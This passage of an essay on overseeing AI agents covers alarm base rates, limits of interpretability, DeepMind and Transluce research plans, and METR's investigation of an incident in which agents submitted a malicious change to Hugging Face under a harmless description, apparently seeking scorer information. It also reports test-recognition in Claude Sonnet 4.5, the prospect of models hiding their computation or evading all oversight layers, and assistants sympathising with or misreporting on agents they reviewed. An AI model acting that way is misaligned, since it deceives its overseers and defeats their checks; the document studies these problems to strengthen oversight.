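As with the hidden-goal probe, most alarms about rare misconduct are false, and people have to spend time on each one. Suppose that agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are bad. A monitor catches 95% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 others. The expected number of alarms is

(0.95 × 10) + (0.01 × 9,990) = 9.5 + 99.9 ≈ 109.

Fewer than 9% of these alarms are real. A person who needs 20 minutes to review each one would spend about 36 hours finding nine or ten bad actions. The table shows how these numbers change under other assumptions.

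| Situation | Alarms to review | Real cases among them | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 109 | 9.5 | 9% | 36 hours |
| Only one bad action in 10,000 | 101 | 0.95 | 1% | 34 hours |
| False alarms on 0.1% of good actions | 19 | 9.5 | 49% | 6 hours |
| A second automatic check on every alarm | 14 | 8.6 | 63% | 5 hours |

In the second row, better-behaved agents barely reduce the reviewer's work, since nearly all of it comes from false alarms. A reviewer who sees a hundred false alarms for each real one may also start dismissing alarms too quickly. In the last row, the second check sends the reviewer 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. This saves most of the reviewer's time but misses about one more bad action. The result depends on the two checks making independent mistakes. If both checks flagged the same harmless actions, the reviewer would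 still face about a hundred false alarms.

Twenty minutes is optimistic for long agent runs. METR says the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators had six days, and reading 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work.

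### Experiments on people who see a model's workings

Older experiments suggest that access to a model's internals can worsen people's judgement by giving them more to read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 participants across a series of experiments estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its estimate from features such as floor area, while others saw only the estimate. The models gave the same predictions but used either two features or eight.

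Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model predicted its output better. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers thought information overload was the likely reason. An overseer's main job is to notice such mistakes, so being able to predict a model's usual output is a poor test of whether a tool helps.

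Professionals had trouble too. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists, observed 11 as they used interpretability tools and surveyed another 197. The tools charted how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much and misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

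These older studies used small models that make predictions from tables of data, while today's overseers work with language models whose tools can answer questions in English. A paragraph from a verbalizer is easier to read than a chart, but it may also be easier to believe when it is wrong. The AI agents in AuditBench had a similar problem to the data scientists, because tools that worked well in isolation often failed to improve their investigations. Researchers can still use the older studies' method, which is to give people a model with known errors and count how many they find with and without the tool.

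### Nanda's argument against relying on interpretability

Even an overseer with unlimited time would face the difficulties that Neel Nanda raises. He thinks a common argument for interpretability, which he once accepted, holds behavioural tests to a strict standard but exempts interpretability from the same scrutiny. The argument is that interpretability is the realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its computation would be much harder.

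Nanda's first reason is that the tools miss things. A network can spread one concept across many neurons, and a sparse autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately. Researchers also have no known correct account of what a real network computes to check their findings against, so they can't be sure how much they have understood. A network also seems to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules alongside its tidier mechanisms. Nanda guesses that an important ability such as deception would be among the tidier mechanisms.

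The hardest problem is proving that something is absent. Finding a mechanism for deception is informative, but an overseer who finds none may have looked in the wrong place. Nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a network, or even 99.99%, would be enough to rule one out. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it.

Nanda concludes that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for AI far more intelligent than people, though he is less confident about what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He still wants interpretability tools as one layer among several. Henry quotes his view that interpretability adds value "so long as it has some signal and is de-correlated".

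The second condition matters a great deal. Suppose a chain-of-thought monitor misses 10% of bad actions and a probe misses 20%. If their misses are independent, only 2% of bad actions get past both. But if the probe misses everything the monitor misses, 10% get past, the same as with the monitor alone. In the Hugging Face case, there is reason to hope for some independence, because a falsified record of a command could mislead a monitor without changing what the model computed when it issued the command.

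If interpretability is only one layer of oversight, as Nanda argues, an overseer who loses control of a probe still has the other layers. But a system that knew about all the layers could look for behaviour that gets past all of them, and the layers would no longer fail independently. Keeping any one layer secret therefore matters less, but the overseer still has a reason not to reveal them all.

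### DeepMind's pragmatic vision

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out a research strategy along these lines in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, the team would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try simple methods first and judge progress by tasks with measurable results. It also admitted, in a passage Henry quotes, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". These behaviours, like the Hugging Face incident, involve large models acting as agents in complex environments with long chains of thought.

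Henry describes a case in which a simple method changed what evaluators knew about a leading model. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. It misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it said it suspected a test. Researchers then found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion, some as simple as the difference between its activations for "this is fictional" and "this is real". When they steered the model away from some of these directions, it misbehaved in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Steering along random directions had no such effect.

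The researchers learned that the perfect score was partly due to the model recognizing the test, without having to explain the whole network. They could also see the result in the model's behavior, without interpreting a chart or a description. The finding still needed careful judgement, because even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios, and Anthropic thinks that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

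The pragmatic approach suits an overseer with a specific question and a way to check the answer. It is less helpful to an investigator who has 1,300 transcripts and doesn't yet know what to ask.

### Transluce's plan for oversight assistants

In January 2026, Transluce published a plan to train AI assistants that specialize in helping people oversee other models. According to Transluce's *Research*, it is now training models to be superhuman at testing other models and answering questions about their behaviour. Transluce argues that ordinary chatbots will become superhuman overseers only when AI in general is superhuman, which would be too late. Specialized assistants could arrive sooner, and organizations that don't build leading models could train them, which would avoid a conflict of interest.

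The plan relies on tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One is to describe when a particular neuron is active:

1. An assistant proposes a description, such as "active on dates".
2. A second model reads only the description and predicts how active the neuron will be on various texts.
3. The developers compare the predictions with the neuron's real activity and train the assistant to write descriptions that predict well.

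Transluce reports that an assistant based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model did better at this than GPT-4, a much larger general model. Another task is searching for prompts that make a model behave badly. Finding one may take millions of attempts, but a judge can quickly confirm, for example, that a reply encourages a user's delusion.

An assistant built this way could help with the alarm problem by reading all 109 flagged actions, discarding the obvious mistakes and showing the reviewer the evidence for the rest. Transluce proposes to measure success by whether people who have used an assistant can correctly answer questions about the overseen system. This measure is sensible because, in the apartment experiments, more information made people worse at the part of the job that mattered.

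Some questions can't be checked quickly. A log can show that an agent opened a file, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. Transluce hopes such questions can be broken into simpler claims that people or programs can verify. It has also had to accept some gaming of its measure, since an assistant can score higher by writing descriptions that suit the second model rather than people. Training the overseen model on an assistant's verdicts would carry the same risk as training against a probe, but using the assistant only for audits would make it less useful to the developer.

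### Who checks the assistants

METR has already had to use AI assistants in a real investigation because nobody could read all the transcripts. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol searched the transcripts, sorted the messages and summarized events. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to follow and often failed to emphasize the most important findings. METR says that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the agents, but that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their errors.

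One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a search for agents that had considered alerting a human, the assistants returned ten cases, three to six of which were real. People could check those ten by hand but had no comparable way to count the cases the search had missed.

There was also reason to doubt the assistants' impartiality, since they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did some of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the assistant's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second assistant review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour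 sound too worrying. Because it ran on the same model, its opinion was hardly independent. METR saw no evidence that either assistant had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

An assistant's work deserves more trust when it can be checked against an outside record. METR's assistants helped to estimate when each agent had taken each action. To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and compared them with the estimates. The median error was 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 more actions as a further check. The investigators had no such record of the agents' motives. An assistant classified 97 of 100 agents as wanting information about the scorer when they joined the attack, but the investigators had no time to examine the classifications closely. The time estimates therefore deserve much more confidence than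 the classifications of motives.

Overseers could create some of the missing records. If they hid 50 transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones and the assistant found 40, they could roughly estimate that it misses one case in five. Real misconduct may be subtler than the planted kind, so they would also need to sample what the assistant had cleared. If it cleared 1,200 transcripts and people read a random 60 without finding anything wrong, they could be 95% confident that it had missed something in fewer than about 5% of the cleared transcripts, which could still mean nearly 60 bad ones. Reading the sample would take 3,000 hours, at 50 hours per transcript.

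An assistant that can use interpretability tools needs this checking even more. If it runs on the same model as the system it investigates, a copy of the overseen system has access to the tools, so access is not really one-sided. A model from another developer or a small specialized model would be safer. Transluce thinks that small assistants are less likely than frontier models to develop unexpected properties. But they may also be less able to understand what a frontier model is doing, so an overseer would have to test them on cases as difficult as those they will be trusted to judge.
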